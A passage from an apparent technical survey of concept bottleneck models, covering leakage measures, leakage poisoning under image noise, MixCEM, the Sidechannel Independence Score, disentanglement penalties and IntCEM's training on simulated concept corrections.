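Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that CEM representations are more interpretable and useful for other tasks. But the same result means that vectors labelled with 28 concepts also contain a good deal of information about bill shapes, tail patterns and other concepts outside the list. Because CUB's majority-vote labels give every bird of a species the same concept labels, information about the species would be enough to predict all 84 of the other concepts. The classifiers take the entire bottleneck as input, so the test can't show which vectors contain this information.

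### Leakage scores

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) define scores for two kinds of leakage. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures unintended information about the label. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures unintended information that one concept's representation carries about another.

In the earlier example of equally common ravens and crows, with "large" missing from the list, the true value of "black beak" provides zero bits about the species. The predicted scores of 0.99 for ravens and 0.80 for crows provide one bit, all of which is concepts-task leakage.

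For the other kind, suppose that half the birds have long tails and that tail length is unrelated to beak colour. The true beak value then gives no information about the tail, but a beak score of 0.99 for long-tailed birds and 0.80 for the rest gives one bit. If a user corrects "long tail", the beak score still contains the network's original prediction about the tail.

Parisini and colleagues found that the two scores predict how a model behaves under corrections strongly, and better than existing measures do. They then examined CEMs as a case study. CEMs have concepts-task leakage by design, because their vectors are meant to carry information that the concept list lacks. The study also found interconcept leakage and a third kind, which they call alignment leakage.

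Interconcept leakage is a more awkward finding for CEMs than leakage about missing concepts, which can at least make up for an incomplete concept list. A listed concept already has its own vector, so a copy of its information in another concept's vector adds little and can conflict with a user's correction.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* proposes an alternative measure of leakage, the quantity I(Y;Ĉ|C) introduced earlier. The researchers estimate it by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts, then subtracting the second classifier's average loss from the first's. If the losses are 1.0 and 0.3 bits, the estimated leakage is 0.7 bits. On artificial data with controlled amounts of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as they should. Gradient-boosted decision trees were the most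 reliable classifiers. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true information quantity, and the researchers attribute this to noise and estimation error. They did not test the measure on CEMs, and it would miss information that one concept carries about another unless that information also helped predict the label.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the original CEM work, replies that leakage does not have to interfere with corrections if the leaked information is missing from the concepts and stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction replaces.

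### Leakage poisoning

In 2025 Espinosa Zarlenga and four co-authors documented a case where leakage clearly does harm. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* they added "salt and pepper" noise to test photographs, setting up to 10% of the colour values to their minimum or maximum at random. A person can still recognise a striped animal despite the noise, so an expert should be able to fix the prediction by correcting concepts. The table gives accuracy after correcting every concept. Its first row estimates the best accuracy possible from the true concept values alone. ProbCBM and IntCEM are the variants described earlier, and MixCEM is the remedy the paper proposes.

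| All concepts corrected | CUB incomplete, clean | CUB incomplete, noisy | AwA2 incomplete, clean | AwA2 incomplete, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts only | 87.6% | 87.6% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Soft CBM | 79.6% | 79.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| ProbCBM | 87.8% | 87.8% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Hybrid CBM | 87.5% | 24.3% | 92.4% | 28.6% |
| CEM | 92.1% | 44.6% | 96.7% | 35.5% |
| IntCEM | 96.1% | 78.0% | 96.8% | 42.1% |
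| MixCEM | 96.6% | 90.4% | 98.5% | 83.7% |

For the soft CBM and ProbCBM, the clean and noisy columns are identical because, once a user has corrected every concept, their label predictors receive the same input for clean and noisy photographs. The CEM's label predictor still receives vectors computed from the noisy photograph. Noise distorts the hidden code and therefore the vectors, so a correction replaces one distorted vector with another. Plots of the CEM's bottleneck showed noisy and clean images forming separate groups, even after the researchers had corrected every concept.

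They call this leakage poisoning. On noisy incomplete CUB, a classifier given only the true concept values reaches 87.6% accuracy, while a CEM given the same values along with the photograph reaches 44.6%. They propose a minimum standard called "bounded intervenability", which requires a corrected model to be at least as accurate, whatever the input, as the best classifier that receives only the corrected concepts.

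Poisoning can occur even with a complete concept list. With all 85 AwA2 concepts corrected, the CEM got 98.9% on clean images and 44.8% on noisy ones. But with the full CUB list, it recovered to 96.1%, perhaps because 112 concepts provide enough corrected vectors to outweigh the distortion.

### The MixCEM remedy

Two observations led to the new design. Standard CBMs recover because a correction puts in a constant. Networks also tend to be less certain of their concept predictions on unfamiliar images. MixCEM therefore keeps a constant part in every vector and fades out the image-specific part when the network is unsure:

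1. For each concept, learn two global vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for all images.
2. For each image, compute two residual vectors from the hidden code. These carry the leaked information.
3. Add the residuals to the global vectors and compute the concept's probability p from the sums, as in a CEM.
4. Scale each residual by 1 − H(p) and add it to its global vector. H(p) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and 1 when p is 0.5.
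5. Mix the "present" and "absent" results using p, and pass the mixtures to a linear label predictor. To correct a concept, a user sets p to 1 or 0 in this step.

Suppose the global "present" vector is (1.0, 0.2) and the residual for one photograph is (0.4, −0.3). At p = 0.97 the uncertainty is 0.19 bits, so 81% of the residual remains and the vector is (1.32, −0.04). At p = 0.6 the uncertainty is 0.97 bits, so 3% of the residual remains and the vector is (1.01, 0.19), nearly the same as the global vector.

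MixCEM's training minimises the usual label and concept errors plus the prior error, which is the label error when the model uses only global vectors chosen by the true concept values. In effect, this third term trains the label predictor for the case where a user corrects every concept and no leakage is available. MixCEM also uses RandInt and randomly drops residuals during training so that the label predictor learns to work without them. At test time, it averages predictions over 50 random selections of residuals. Platt scaling, a standard adjustment made after training, brings the concept probabilities closer to the true frequencies. The gate in step 4 needs this adjustment because a network that is confidently wrong about an unusual image would let the bad residual through.

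The prior error seems to account for much of MixCEM's response to corrections. On a smaller version of incomplete CUB, MixCEM still responded well to corrections with the concept error removed, but corrections were less effective when the prior error had a small weight. Dropping residuals made little difference on that dataset but helped noticeably on CelebA.

On noisy AwA2 images with the full concept list, MixCEM got 100% after full correction, against the CEM's 44.8%. Without noise or corrections, it stayed within about two points of the CEM on every dataset. When test images were shrunk to a quarter of their size, MixCEM also beat CEM and IntCEM by up to about 20 points with all concepts corrected. In another test, models trained on handwritten digits had to judge from photographs of house numbers whether 11 digits added up to more than a quarter of the maximum, with only five of the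 digits supplied as concepts. After full correction, MixCEM's ROC-AUC was about 31 points above the CEM's, but only about 3 above ProbCBM's.

MixCEM did not do best in every test. On noisy images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class photo dataset, the fully corrected MixCEM reached 88.9% accuracy, slightly below a soft CBM (89.3%) and ProbCBM (90.9%). This may be because the dataset's concept labels came from a vision-language model and contain errors. ProbCBM also did better than MixCEM before any corrections on a version of CUB whose training backgrounds revealed the species, when the backgrounds changed and the concept list was complete.

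MixCEM also needs many corrections before it becomes useful on badly corrupted images. On noisy incomplete CUB, it scored 11.6% with no corrections, 40.7% with two-fifths of the concept groups corrected and 68.6% with three-fifths. If the noise keeps the expert from identifying a concept too, nobody can correct it, and the researchers acknowledge that some poisoning may then get through.

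## Measuring and limiting reliance on the side channel

A model can take its answers from the side channel even when its concept list contains everything the task needs, and completeness scores don't detect this. In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure this reliance by switching the side channel off and counting how many predicted labels stay the same. They also turn this measure into a training penalty.

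### Readable functions and readable inputs

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability that people often confuse. A model has functional interpretability if a person can follow how the label predictor turns its inputs into a label, for example through a short list of weights or a logical rule. It has representation interpretability if the label predictor relies on inputs that a person understands, which here means the named concepts.

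A linear label predictor that puts all its weight on one side-channel neuron has only functional interpretability. Its rule might be as simple as "raven if z is above 0.5", but nobody knows what the neuron's value z stands for. A hard CBM with a deep network as its label predictor has only representation interpretability. Each of its 112 inputs is a named yes-or-no concept, but a user can't trace how the hidden layers combine them. The user can still change any input and see what happens to the label, knowing that nothing else from the photograph affects it.

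The new score covers representation interpretability only. A person has to judge functional interpretability by looking at the type of label predictor.

### Default mode and bottleneck mode

In default mode, the model runs normally and computes the side channel z from the input. In bottleneck mode, z comes from a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input:

p_b(y|x) = Σ_{c,z} p(c|x) · p(z) · p(y|c,z)

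The concepts still come from the photograph and the label predictor is unchanged. The only difference from the general formula for side-channel models is that p(z) replaces p(z|x).

One choice for p(z) is the distribution of side-channel values across the training set. If the network outputs one fixed vector per image, this would mean running the label predictor once for every training image, or about 200,000 times for CelebA. Debot and Marra use the average of those vectors instead. When they train with the penalty, they learn p(z) as a single vector along with the model's other parameters.

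In bottleneck mode, a CEM uses fixed "present" and "absent" vectors for each concept and mixes them according to the concept probabilities. It then works like a CBM with longer concept codes.

An average can be a poor substitute for "no information". If z is near 1 for large birds and near −1 for small ones, its average is near 0, a value the label predictor may never have received in training. Some predicted labels could then change because the input is unfamiliar. Debot and Marra use the average for models trained without the penalty and the learned vector for models trained with it, so part of the difference between the two groups' scores may come from the different ways of switching the side channel off.

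### The score on ten photographs

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs that get the same label in both modes:

SIS = (1/N) · Σ_i 1[ŷ_default(x_i) = ŷ_bottleneck(x_i)]

The bracket equals 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the concepts record whether a bird's wings and beak are black, and the side channel has learned to encode size. In bottleneck mode, the model labels every black bird "crow" because crows are the more common of the two black species.

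| Photograph | True species | Default mode | Bottleneck mode | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crow | crow | crow | yes |
| 2 | crow | crow | crow | yes |
| 3 | crow | crow | crow | yes |
| 4 | crow | raven | crow | no |
| 5 | raven | raven | crow | no |
| 6 | raven | raven | crow | no |
| 7 | raven | raven | crow | no |
| 8 | swan | swan | swan | yes |
| 9 | swan | swan | swan | yes |
| 10 | swan | swan | swan | yes |

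Six of the ten labels match, so SIS is 60%. The score does not depend on the true species. Accuracy falls 20 points, from 90% in default mode to 70% in bottleneck mode, although 40% of the labels changed. The drop is smaller than the share of changed labels because switching off the side channel corrected the label for photograph 4.

When exactly one mode is right, the two modes predict different labels, so SIS can't exceed 100% minus the gap between their accuracies. This limits what any training method can achieve with an incomplete concept list. On incomplete AwA2, a model with the ordinary network's accuracy (92.5%) in default mode and the hard CBM's (68.2%) in bottleneck mode would have an SIS of at most 75.7%.

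SIS is an estimate from a sample, so it needs a margin of error. Debot and Marra give the example of an SIS of 60% on 1,000 inputs, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 2 points. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent results can stray from its true value, gives a wider interval:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2N), which is 0.043 for N = 1,000, so the interval is about plus or minus 4.3 points. The usual normal approximation gives 3.0 points, which is still more than 2. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 4,600 inputs to guarantee plus or minus 2 points. With the ten photographs above, it gives plus or minus 43 points.

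### The penalty

Debot and Marra add a penalty for side-channel reliance to the training loss:

L = L_task + L_concept + w · R

Here R is the penalty and w is its weight. SIS can't serve as R unchanged, because it is a count. A small change to the network usually leaves every label as it was, so the count gives gradient descent no direction to follow. R has to compare the probabilities behind the labels. The cross-entropy between the two modes is one quantity that does this:

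R = −Σ_y p_default(y|x) · log p_b(y|x)

If default mode gives "raven" 0.9 and "crow" 0.1, and bottleneck mode gives 0.3 and 0.7, R is 1.12. If bottleneck mode also gives 0.9 and 0.1, R falls to 0.33, its minimum for that default prediction. The model can lower R by basing more of its decision on the concepts or by using the side channel less.

The weight w lets a developer choose how much accuracy to give up. Debot and Marra tried twelve values from 0.0001 to 5, as well as no penalty.

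### Results on faces and sums

Debot and Marra ran tests on two datasets. For CelebA, they used male, young and attractive as the labels and the other face attributes as concepts, which are not enough to determine the labels. In MNIST-Addition, the input is a pair of handwritten digit images and the label is the sum of the digits. The concepts are the identities of the two digits, so they determine the sum.

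They compared five models:

- a hybrid CBM whose label predictor is a neural network;
- the same model with a linear label predictor;
- a CEM, also with a neural network as its label predictor;
- the Deep Concept Reasoner, which writes a logical rule for each input;
- the Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR), which learns a fixed set of rules and uses the side channel to pick one for each input.

All five rounded their concept values to yes or no, and none used the label error to train the concept encoder. Information leaking through soft concept values therefore can't explain the results.

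When trained for accuracy alone, the models had low SIS, even the hybrid and the CEM on digit sums, where the concepts are sufficient and a neural label predictor can compute the sum from them. Ordinary training does not favor a concept over an equally useful side-channel neuron. With the penalty, these two models kept high accuracy on the sums while barely using the side channel.

The linear model was either very accurate with an SIS near zero, or independent of the side channel and very inaccurate. A linear predictor can't determine from the digits alone whether their sum is 9, for the same reason it can't compute XOR. The score would have to be positive for 0 + 9 and 9 + 0 but negative for 0 + 0 and 9 + 9, and no set of weights on the digits can do this.

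This result also depends on the form of the output. Debot and Marra's linear layer makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each possible sum. If the model instead picked the sum with the highest score, a linear layer could add the digits perfectly. It would give each possible sum s the score 2st − s², where t is the total of the two digits, and this score is highest when s = t. The same method lets one neuron encode 200 bird species.

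CMR should have avoided the problem, because in bottleneck mode it applies all its rules at once and outputs "yes" if any of them does, but it did not learn a good enough set of rules. Debot and Marra replaced most of them with rules from decision trees trained on the true digits and sums, and the modified model had near-perfect accuracy and SIS.

On CelebA, the penalty allowed a gradual trade of accuracy for SIS, and at one point SIS improved with almost no loss of accuracy. The most accurate linear model got 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for the "young" label belonged to unnamed side-channel neurons. With it, the large weights belonged to concepts such as gray hair, and most of the total weight moved from the side channel to the concepts. Weight size is only a rough guide to influence, because a side-channel neuron can make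 up for a small weight by taking large values.

The penalty also made models respond more to corrected concepts, as expected when less of the decision comes from a source that users can't edit.

### Why complete concepts can have a low SIS

If a linear model puts all its weight on one side-channel neuron and the concepts determine that neuron's value, the model's completeness ratio is 1. But in bottleneck mode the neuron is held constant, so the model predicts the same species for every photograph. With 200 equally common species, only about 0.5% of these predictions would match the ones it makes in default mode.

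The ratio replaces the side channel with a trained network's prediction of it from the concepts, so it does not detect a side channel that copies the concepts, whereas SIS uses a replacement value that does not depend on them. Debot and Marra considered using the network's prediction in bottleneck mode, since it would let a linear predictor handle XOR and digit sums. They decided against it because the network would be an opaque step between the concepts and the label.

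They apply the same reasoning to rules. Suppose the Deep Concept Reasoner correctly answers "yes" with a rule that requires five concepts, all of which are present. The rule "yes if the first concept is present" would have given the same answer, and so would "always yes", which doesn't use concepts. The user sees which rule the side channel produced, but not why it produced that rule.

### Making the side channel independent of the concepts

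An older approach controls what the side channel contains instead of how much the model uses it. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, tried to make the residual statistically independent of the concepts, so that it could hold only information the concepts lack. Researchers call this disentanglement. During training, the label predictor received the true concepts, and the label error could change the residual but not the concept values. They compared three methods with a residual that had no restriction:

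1. **Iterative normalisation** rescales and rotates the joined list of concept and residual values until they are roughly uncorrelated. It is a layer in the network, not a penalty.
2. **The cross-correlation penalty** adds up the squared covariances between concepts and residual values in each training batch. As published, the formula skips pairs with the same index, such as concept 1 and residual value 1, although these pairs can leak as much as any other.
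3. **The mutual information penalty** trains a small network q to predict the residual r from the concepts c. The penalty is the average of log q(r|c) for pairs from the same image minus its average for mismatched pairs. It is near zero when knowing the concepts doesn't help q.

The first two methods detect only linear relationships. A residual neuron that holds the XOR of two coin-flip concepts is uncorrelated with each concept, yet the two concepts together determine it completely. Mutual information is zero only if the concepts and the residual are independent, although in practice the penalty depends on how good q is.

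Zabounidis and colleagues measured accuracy in four situations: normally, with the true concepts, with the concepts of another randomly chosen image, and with the residual of another image. For CIFAR-100, the concepts were the dataset's 20 groups of five classes, so knowing only the group allows at most 20% accuracy.

| Dataset and model | Normal | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Another image's residual |
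|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100, unrestricted residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-correlation | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, iterative normalisation | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, mutual information | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| CUB, no residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| CUB, unrestricted residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
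| CUB, cross-correlation | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| CUB, iterative normalisation | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| CUB, mutual information | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

The unrestricted bird model shows the same behaviour that Debot and Marra found on digit sums. Its 112 concepts determine the species, yet it was right 75% of the time when given another bird's concepts and only 4% of the time when given another bird's residual. The 4% figure somewhat overstates the model's reliance on the residual, because another bird's residual is evidence for the wrong species, while a constant would be neutral.

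Correcting concepts doesn't fully reveal how much a model relies on the side channel. On CUB, iterative normalisation and the mutual information penalty both reached 96% accuracy with true concepts. With another bird's concepts, accuracy was 60% for iterative normalisation and 19% for the mutual information penalty. A model can therefore do well when the concepts are right even if it mostly ignores them when they conflict with the residual.

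CIFAR-100 suits the mutual information penalty well because a residual could number the classes within each group from 1 to 5. This number would carry no information about the group but would identify the class once the group is known. Such a model would be right about 5% of the time if given another image's group and at most 20% of the time if given another image's number. The measured accuracies of 8% and 11% are close to this pattern.

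*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) uses adversarial training to keep concept information out of the model's unsupervised layer. A linear classifier is trained to predict the concepts from the layer's output, while the layer is trained to make the classifier fail. Because the classifier is linear, it can fail even when the layer still encodes concept information nonlinearly.

### When independence costs accuracy

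On CIFAR-100, the mutual information penalty did not lower accuracy in normal use. It lowered accuracy by 3 points on CUB and by 5 points on knee x-rays, from 72% with an unrestricted residual to 67%. The concepts in CUB and the x-ray dataset are complete, so the residual can't supply missing information, but it can give the label predictor a second estimate of a concept that the concept encoder got wrong. A residual that is independent of the concepts can't provide that second estimate, which probably explains the lower accuracy.

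Making the side channel independent of the concepts can reduce accuracy much more when the side channel helps a simple label predictor combine concepts. The extra neurons that let a linear layer compute XOR are functions of the concepts, so a side channel independent of the concepts can't contain them. Debot and Marra make the same point about CMR. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the task, a side channel independent of them has no useful information for selecting a rule, so the selection is effectively random.

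Poor concept labels are another problem. Zabounidis and colleagues also trained on CUB's original annotations, without the majority vote. The mutual information penalty lowered accuracy from 76% to 73%. Replacing each bird's concepts with another bird's lowered accuracy only to 74% with an unrestricted residual, but to 54% with the penalty. The penalty made the model depend on noisy concept values that the unrestricted model benefited from ignoring.

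Marcou and colleagues object for a different reason. They want correcting a concept to update the residual too, which is possible only if the residual partly depends on the concepts. But they don't think the residual should copy the concepts.

Debot and Marra argue that independence is neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to rely on its concepts. It isn't sufficient because the CIFAR-100 model's residual is nearly independent of the groups, but the model's accuracy still falls from 60% to 11% without the right residual. Independence isn't necessary either, because a side channel can contain a copy of every concept and do no harm if the label predictor ignores it.

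### Dropping the side channel or fitting it later

Side-channel dropout is a simpler method in which Debot and Marra set the whole side channel to zero with a fixed probability for each training batch, so the label predictor had to learn to work from the concepts alone on some batches. They took the idea from CREAM, a 2025 concept bottleneck model that regularises its side channel so that it only supplements the concepts.

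On CelebA, dropout raised the hybrid model's SIS only as far as it could without losing accuracy. This makes sense, because dropout trains the model to do well both with and without the side channel, but doesn't train the two predictions to agree. If the concepts alone put "young" at 50% and the side channel raises it to 95%, the model minimizes its dropout loss by predicting 50% without the side channel and 95% with it. The SIS penalty directly penalizes that difference. The comparison may be slightly unfair to dropout, because Debot and Marra's general procedure scores models trained without the penalty by replacing the side channel with its average, while dropout trains a model with the side channel set to zero.

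The other alternative fits the concept part of the model separately. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, compute the class scores as the sum of two linear predictors, one for the named concepts and one for a set of learned residual vectors. Each batch goes through the network twice:

1. The concept predictor learns to predict the label without the residual.
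2. The concept predictor stays fixed while the residual vectors and their predictor learn to improve the combined answer.

This makes the concept part as accurate as it can be on its own, because the residual never affects its training. But the residual can still override its prediction on any input. When Debot and Marra adapted the method to their hybrid on CelebA, SIS rose only slightly.

The residual in PCBM-h, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit after freezing the concept predictor, has the same freedom. Their published accuracies imply that labels with and without the residual agree on at most 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 84.0% of CIFAR-100 images. Agreement is this high only if every label the residual changes goes from wrong to right.

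### What matching labels can hide

A high SIS can come from unbalanced classes. Suppose a model ignores its concepts and answers "zebra" for 10% of images. In bottleneck mode it always answers "not zebra", so its SIS is 90%. As with completeness scores, it is useful to compare SIS with the share of the most common answer. Debot and Marra partly address this problem on digit sums, where almost every yes-or-no answer is "no", by counting a match only if all the answers for an input are the same in both modes.

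SIS also does not measure how strongly each mode supports its label. In a two-class task, if removing the side channel lowers the probability of "raven" from 0.99 to 0.51, the label stays the same and the input counts as independent, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a change. If the training penalty compares probabilities, it avoids this problem because it scales with the difference.

The score compares only labels, so a model can have a perfect SIS and still ignore corrections. The linear rule from earlier predicts "raven" if 2 × large + 10 × z − 6 is positive. Suppose large is 0 or 1, and the network classifies half the birds as large. If z is 0.9 for those birds and 0.1 for the rest, its average is 0.5.

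| | Default score | Bottleneck score | Label in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged large | 2 + 9 − 6 = 5 | 2 + 5 − 6 = 1 | raven |
| Judged not large | 0 + 1 − 6 = −5 | 0 + 5 − 6 = −1 | crow |

The labels always match, so SIS is 100%. Now suppose the network misjudges a raven as small and a birdwatcher changes "large" from 0 to 1. The default score rises from −5 to −3, and the answer is still "crow". The side channel decides every label, but SIS doesn't detect this because the concept gives the same label until someone changes it. Computing SIS again after correcting the concepts would reveal the problem, because the corrected score in bottleneck mode is 1 and the answer is "raven".

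SIS also doesn't account for information leaked through the concept values. In a model with soft concepts, this information still reaches the label predictor in bottleneck mode. Debot and Marra use hard concepts to avoid this, but rounding isn't a complete remedy because a pattern of 112 yes-or-no values can still identify a species.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* tests where the information in concept scores comes from by training classifiers on the scores of different networks. The classifiers got 72% of species right when each score could depend on the whole photograph, and 43% when each could depend only on a small patch. Even the patch-based scores often relied on the wrong part of the bird, using the head for concepts about the body, wings and tail. In CEMs, covering the part of the bird that a concept describes barely changed the concept's score. A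 model whose "curved beak" score actually tracks the species could have an SIS of 100% and still give misleading explanations.

The same paper measures a model's bypass gap, which is its accuracy minus that of a new classifier trained only on its concept scores. The gap was largest for CEMs, whose predictions the researchers couldn't reconstruct from the concept scores. Like a completeness score, the gap depends on how well the concept scores could predict the label, whether or not the model uses them. The model with all its weight on one side-channel neuron would have a gap near zero if its concepts were complete and accurate, even though its SIS would be close to the minimum.

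## Training that keeps concept corrections effective

Whether a correction changes the answer depends on the label predictor's weights as well as the architecture. Under the earlier rule, 2 × large + 10 × z − 6, a misjudged raven (z = 0.1) stays a "crow" after a birdwatcher corrects "large". The same hybrid CBM could instead have the weights swapped, 10 × large + 2 × z − 6, and then the same correction gives a score of 4.2 and the answer "raven".

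Hybrid CBMs respond weakly to concept corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from this that no property of the concept representations can guarantee responsiveness on its own, because the label predictor may not use them. The SIS penalty addresses this problem by reducing the side channel's influence. Another approach is to train the label predictor on corrected concepts, so that it learns to respond to corrections.

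### IntCEM: practising on simulated corrections

RandInt already corrects random concepts during training, but in *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues identified two weaknesses in it. It penalises a wrong label equally however many concepts have been corrected, so the model has no incentive to do better with more corrections. It also treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected, whereas a person with limited time would start with the most useful ones.

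Their 2023 model, IntCEM, adds a policy to a CEM. The policy is a network that takes the current concept vectors and a record of which concepts the user has corrected, and outputs how promising each concept is to correct next. A training step works as follows:

1. Correct each concept with probability 0.25, as RandInt does.
2. Draw a number T of further corrections, from 1 up to a cap that varies between 2 and 6 during training.
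3. Let the policy pick a concept, correct it from the dataset, and repeat until there are T new corrections.
4. Compute the label error before and after these T corrections.

The training loss has three parts:

L = λ_roll · L_roll + L_pred + λ_concept · L_concept

L_concept is the usual concept error. L_pred combines the two label errors and gives more weight to the one after the corrections:

L_pred = (error before + γ^T · error after) / (1 + γ^T)

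With γ = 1.1, the error after the corrections gets 52% of the weight when T = 1 and 64% when T = 6. Training therefore penalizes a mistake more heavily when the model has received more corrections.

L_roll trains the policy to imitate a greedy oracle called Skyline. At each step, Skyline picks the concept whose correction would most raise the probability of the right label. If the right label is "raven", and correcting "large" would raise its probability from 0.4 to 0.9 while correcting "black beak" would change nothing, Skyline picks "large". This requires the right label, so Skyline can guide the policy during training but can't choose corrections for a user afterwards.

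The table gives results without any corrections. A larger λ_roll puts more emphasis on learning which concepts to ask for.

| | CEM | IntCEM, λ_roll = 0.1 | IntCEM, λ_roll = 1 | IntCEM, λ_roll = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, species accuracy | 79.0% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 76.2% |
| CUB, concept ROC-AUC | 94.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 89.6% |
| CUB incomplete, species accuracy | 75.5% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 70.4% |
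| CelebA, task accuracy | 31.0% | 30.7% | 32.9% | 38.1% |

Without corrections, IntCEM was a little less accurate on birds, and at λ_roll = 5 its concept predictions were clearly worse. Correcting a random quarter of the concepts raised its accuracy by about 10 points on CUB and CelebA, and it then beat every other model. After many corrections, IntCEM did better with corrections in random order than CEM did with corrections in Skyline's order.

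When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained an IntCEM on random sequences of corrections instead of sequences chosen by the learned policy, it gained less from corrections at test time. The policy was also at least as good as CooP, an existing selection method, at choosing which concept a person should check next, and it was up to twice as fast.

IntCEM's vectors also contained more leaked information than those of CBMs and CEMs. This makes sense, because that information survives a correction in a CEM, and the loss rewards the model for using it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggested that leakage might be a healthy by-product in models built to accommodate it. They also warned that IntCEM responds more strongly to corrections of any kind, including malicious ones. MixCEM has since outperformed it on the incomplete bird and animal benchmarks, by a wide margin on noisy images.

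### The argument for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga developed that suggestion into a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026. He argues that concept sets are normally incomplete, and that the label predictor can then get the missing information only through leakage, which he defines broadly enough to include side channels. Forbidding leakage therefore lowers accuracy, and he cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability.

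He defends only leakage that supplies the missing information without interfering with corrections, which he calls benign. To define it, he splits each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which a correction leaves unchanged. R stands for all the residuals together. Benign leakage has to meet two conditions.

**Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

The residuals must hold all the information about the label that is in the photograph but not in the true concepts. For example, if "large" is missing from the concept list, a residual must encode the bird's size without errors to be sufficient for telling ravens from crows.

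**Localisation:** I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The left side is what the correctable component of concept i adds once the residual and the other concepts' representations are known. It should match the right side, which is what the true value of concept i adds to the other true concepts.

Suppose "large" is now on the list. Its true value adds one bit when the bird is either a raven or a crow. If the residual has also learned size, the correctable component adds nothing beyond the residual, so the left side is zero and localisation fails. Corrections lose their effect when the residual duplicates a listed concept in this way. Separate neurons for concepts and residuals are therefore not enough to satisfy the condition.

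### The intervention loss

Information quantities like these are hard to optimise directly. Espinosa Zarlenga instead adds one term to the usual loss, the label error after correcting every listed concept:

L_int = E[L_y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

L_total = L_CBM + λ_int · L_int

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck for photograph x with every concept set to its true value, and L_y is the label error. The residual still comes from the photograph. MixCEM's prior error is similar but excludes the image-specific residuals. Computing L_int takes only one extra pass through the label predictor, and adding it to a CEM lengthened training by about 10%.

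For the misjudged raven, with "large" corrected to 1 and z = 0.1, the rule 2 × large + 10 × z − 6 gives "raven" a probability of 5%, for a loss of about 3. Swapping the weights to get 10 × large + 2 × z − 6 raises the probability to 99% and cuts the loss to about 0.01. Training with L_int on such cases moves weight from the side channel's estimate of size to the concept, because the corrected concept is always right.

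The link to sufficiency takes four steps:

1. After every correction, the label predictor receives the true concepts C and the residual R. The lowest average loss it can reach from these is the uncertainty that remains about the label, H(Y|C,R).
2. That uncertainty equals H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).
3. H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so better residuals lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C).
4. The network computes R from the photograph, so I(Y;R|C) can't exceed I(Y;X|C). When it reaches that ceiling, the residual is sufficient.

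In the raven and crow example without "large", H(Y|C) is one bit. If the residual supplies 0.6 bits, the loss can't fall below 0.4 bits. The loss can reach zero only if the residual identifies the bird's size every time.

The proof assumes that the label predictor can represent the true probabilities, which a linear layer often can't. It also assumes that a correction leaves the residual intact. In a soft CBM, the leaked information is in the concept value, so a correction erases it. On incomplete AwA2, jointly trained soft CBMs with L_int started out more accurate than independently trained ones, but their accuracy fell when corrections began.

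The proof also concerns the average over all possible data, but a network trained on few images can memorise them. Espinosa Zarlenga had this problem with SUN, a dataset of 717 scene categories with only about 20 images each. He switched off a random 75% of the residual's neurons at each training step to keep it from memorising the images.

There is no such proof for localisation, which the derivation above assumes and L_int does not directly require. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it appears anyway because of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to settle on simpler solutions when several fit. During training with L_int, the true value of "large" always arrives in the same place. The simple solution is for the label predictor to read it there and for the encoder to use the residual for everything else. The alternative is to predict "large", encode it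 again in the residual and still encode the rest. He expects training to find the simple solution when λ_int is high.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require any bias towards simplicity, is that corrected values are accurate. A copy of "large" in the residual is only an estimate, so the label predictor does better by relying on the corrected value. His experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

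He also presents L_int as a general form of several older methods. For example, independent training, in which the label predictor learns only from true concepts, is the limit as λ_int grows. He describes RandInt as an approximation of L_int, but RandInt almost always trains on images with only some concepts corrected, which L_int never includes. This difference matters because sufficiency and localisation together don't guarantee that a correction is harmless, as Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

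### Tests with 22 bird concepts

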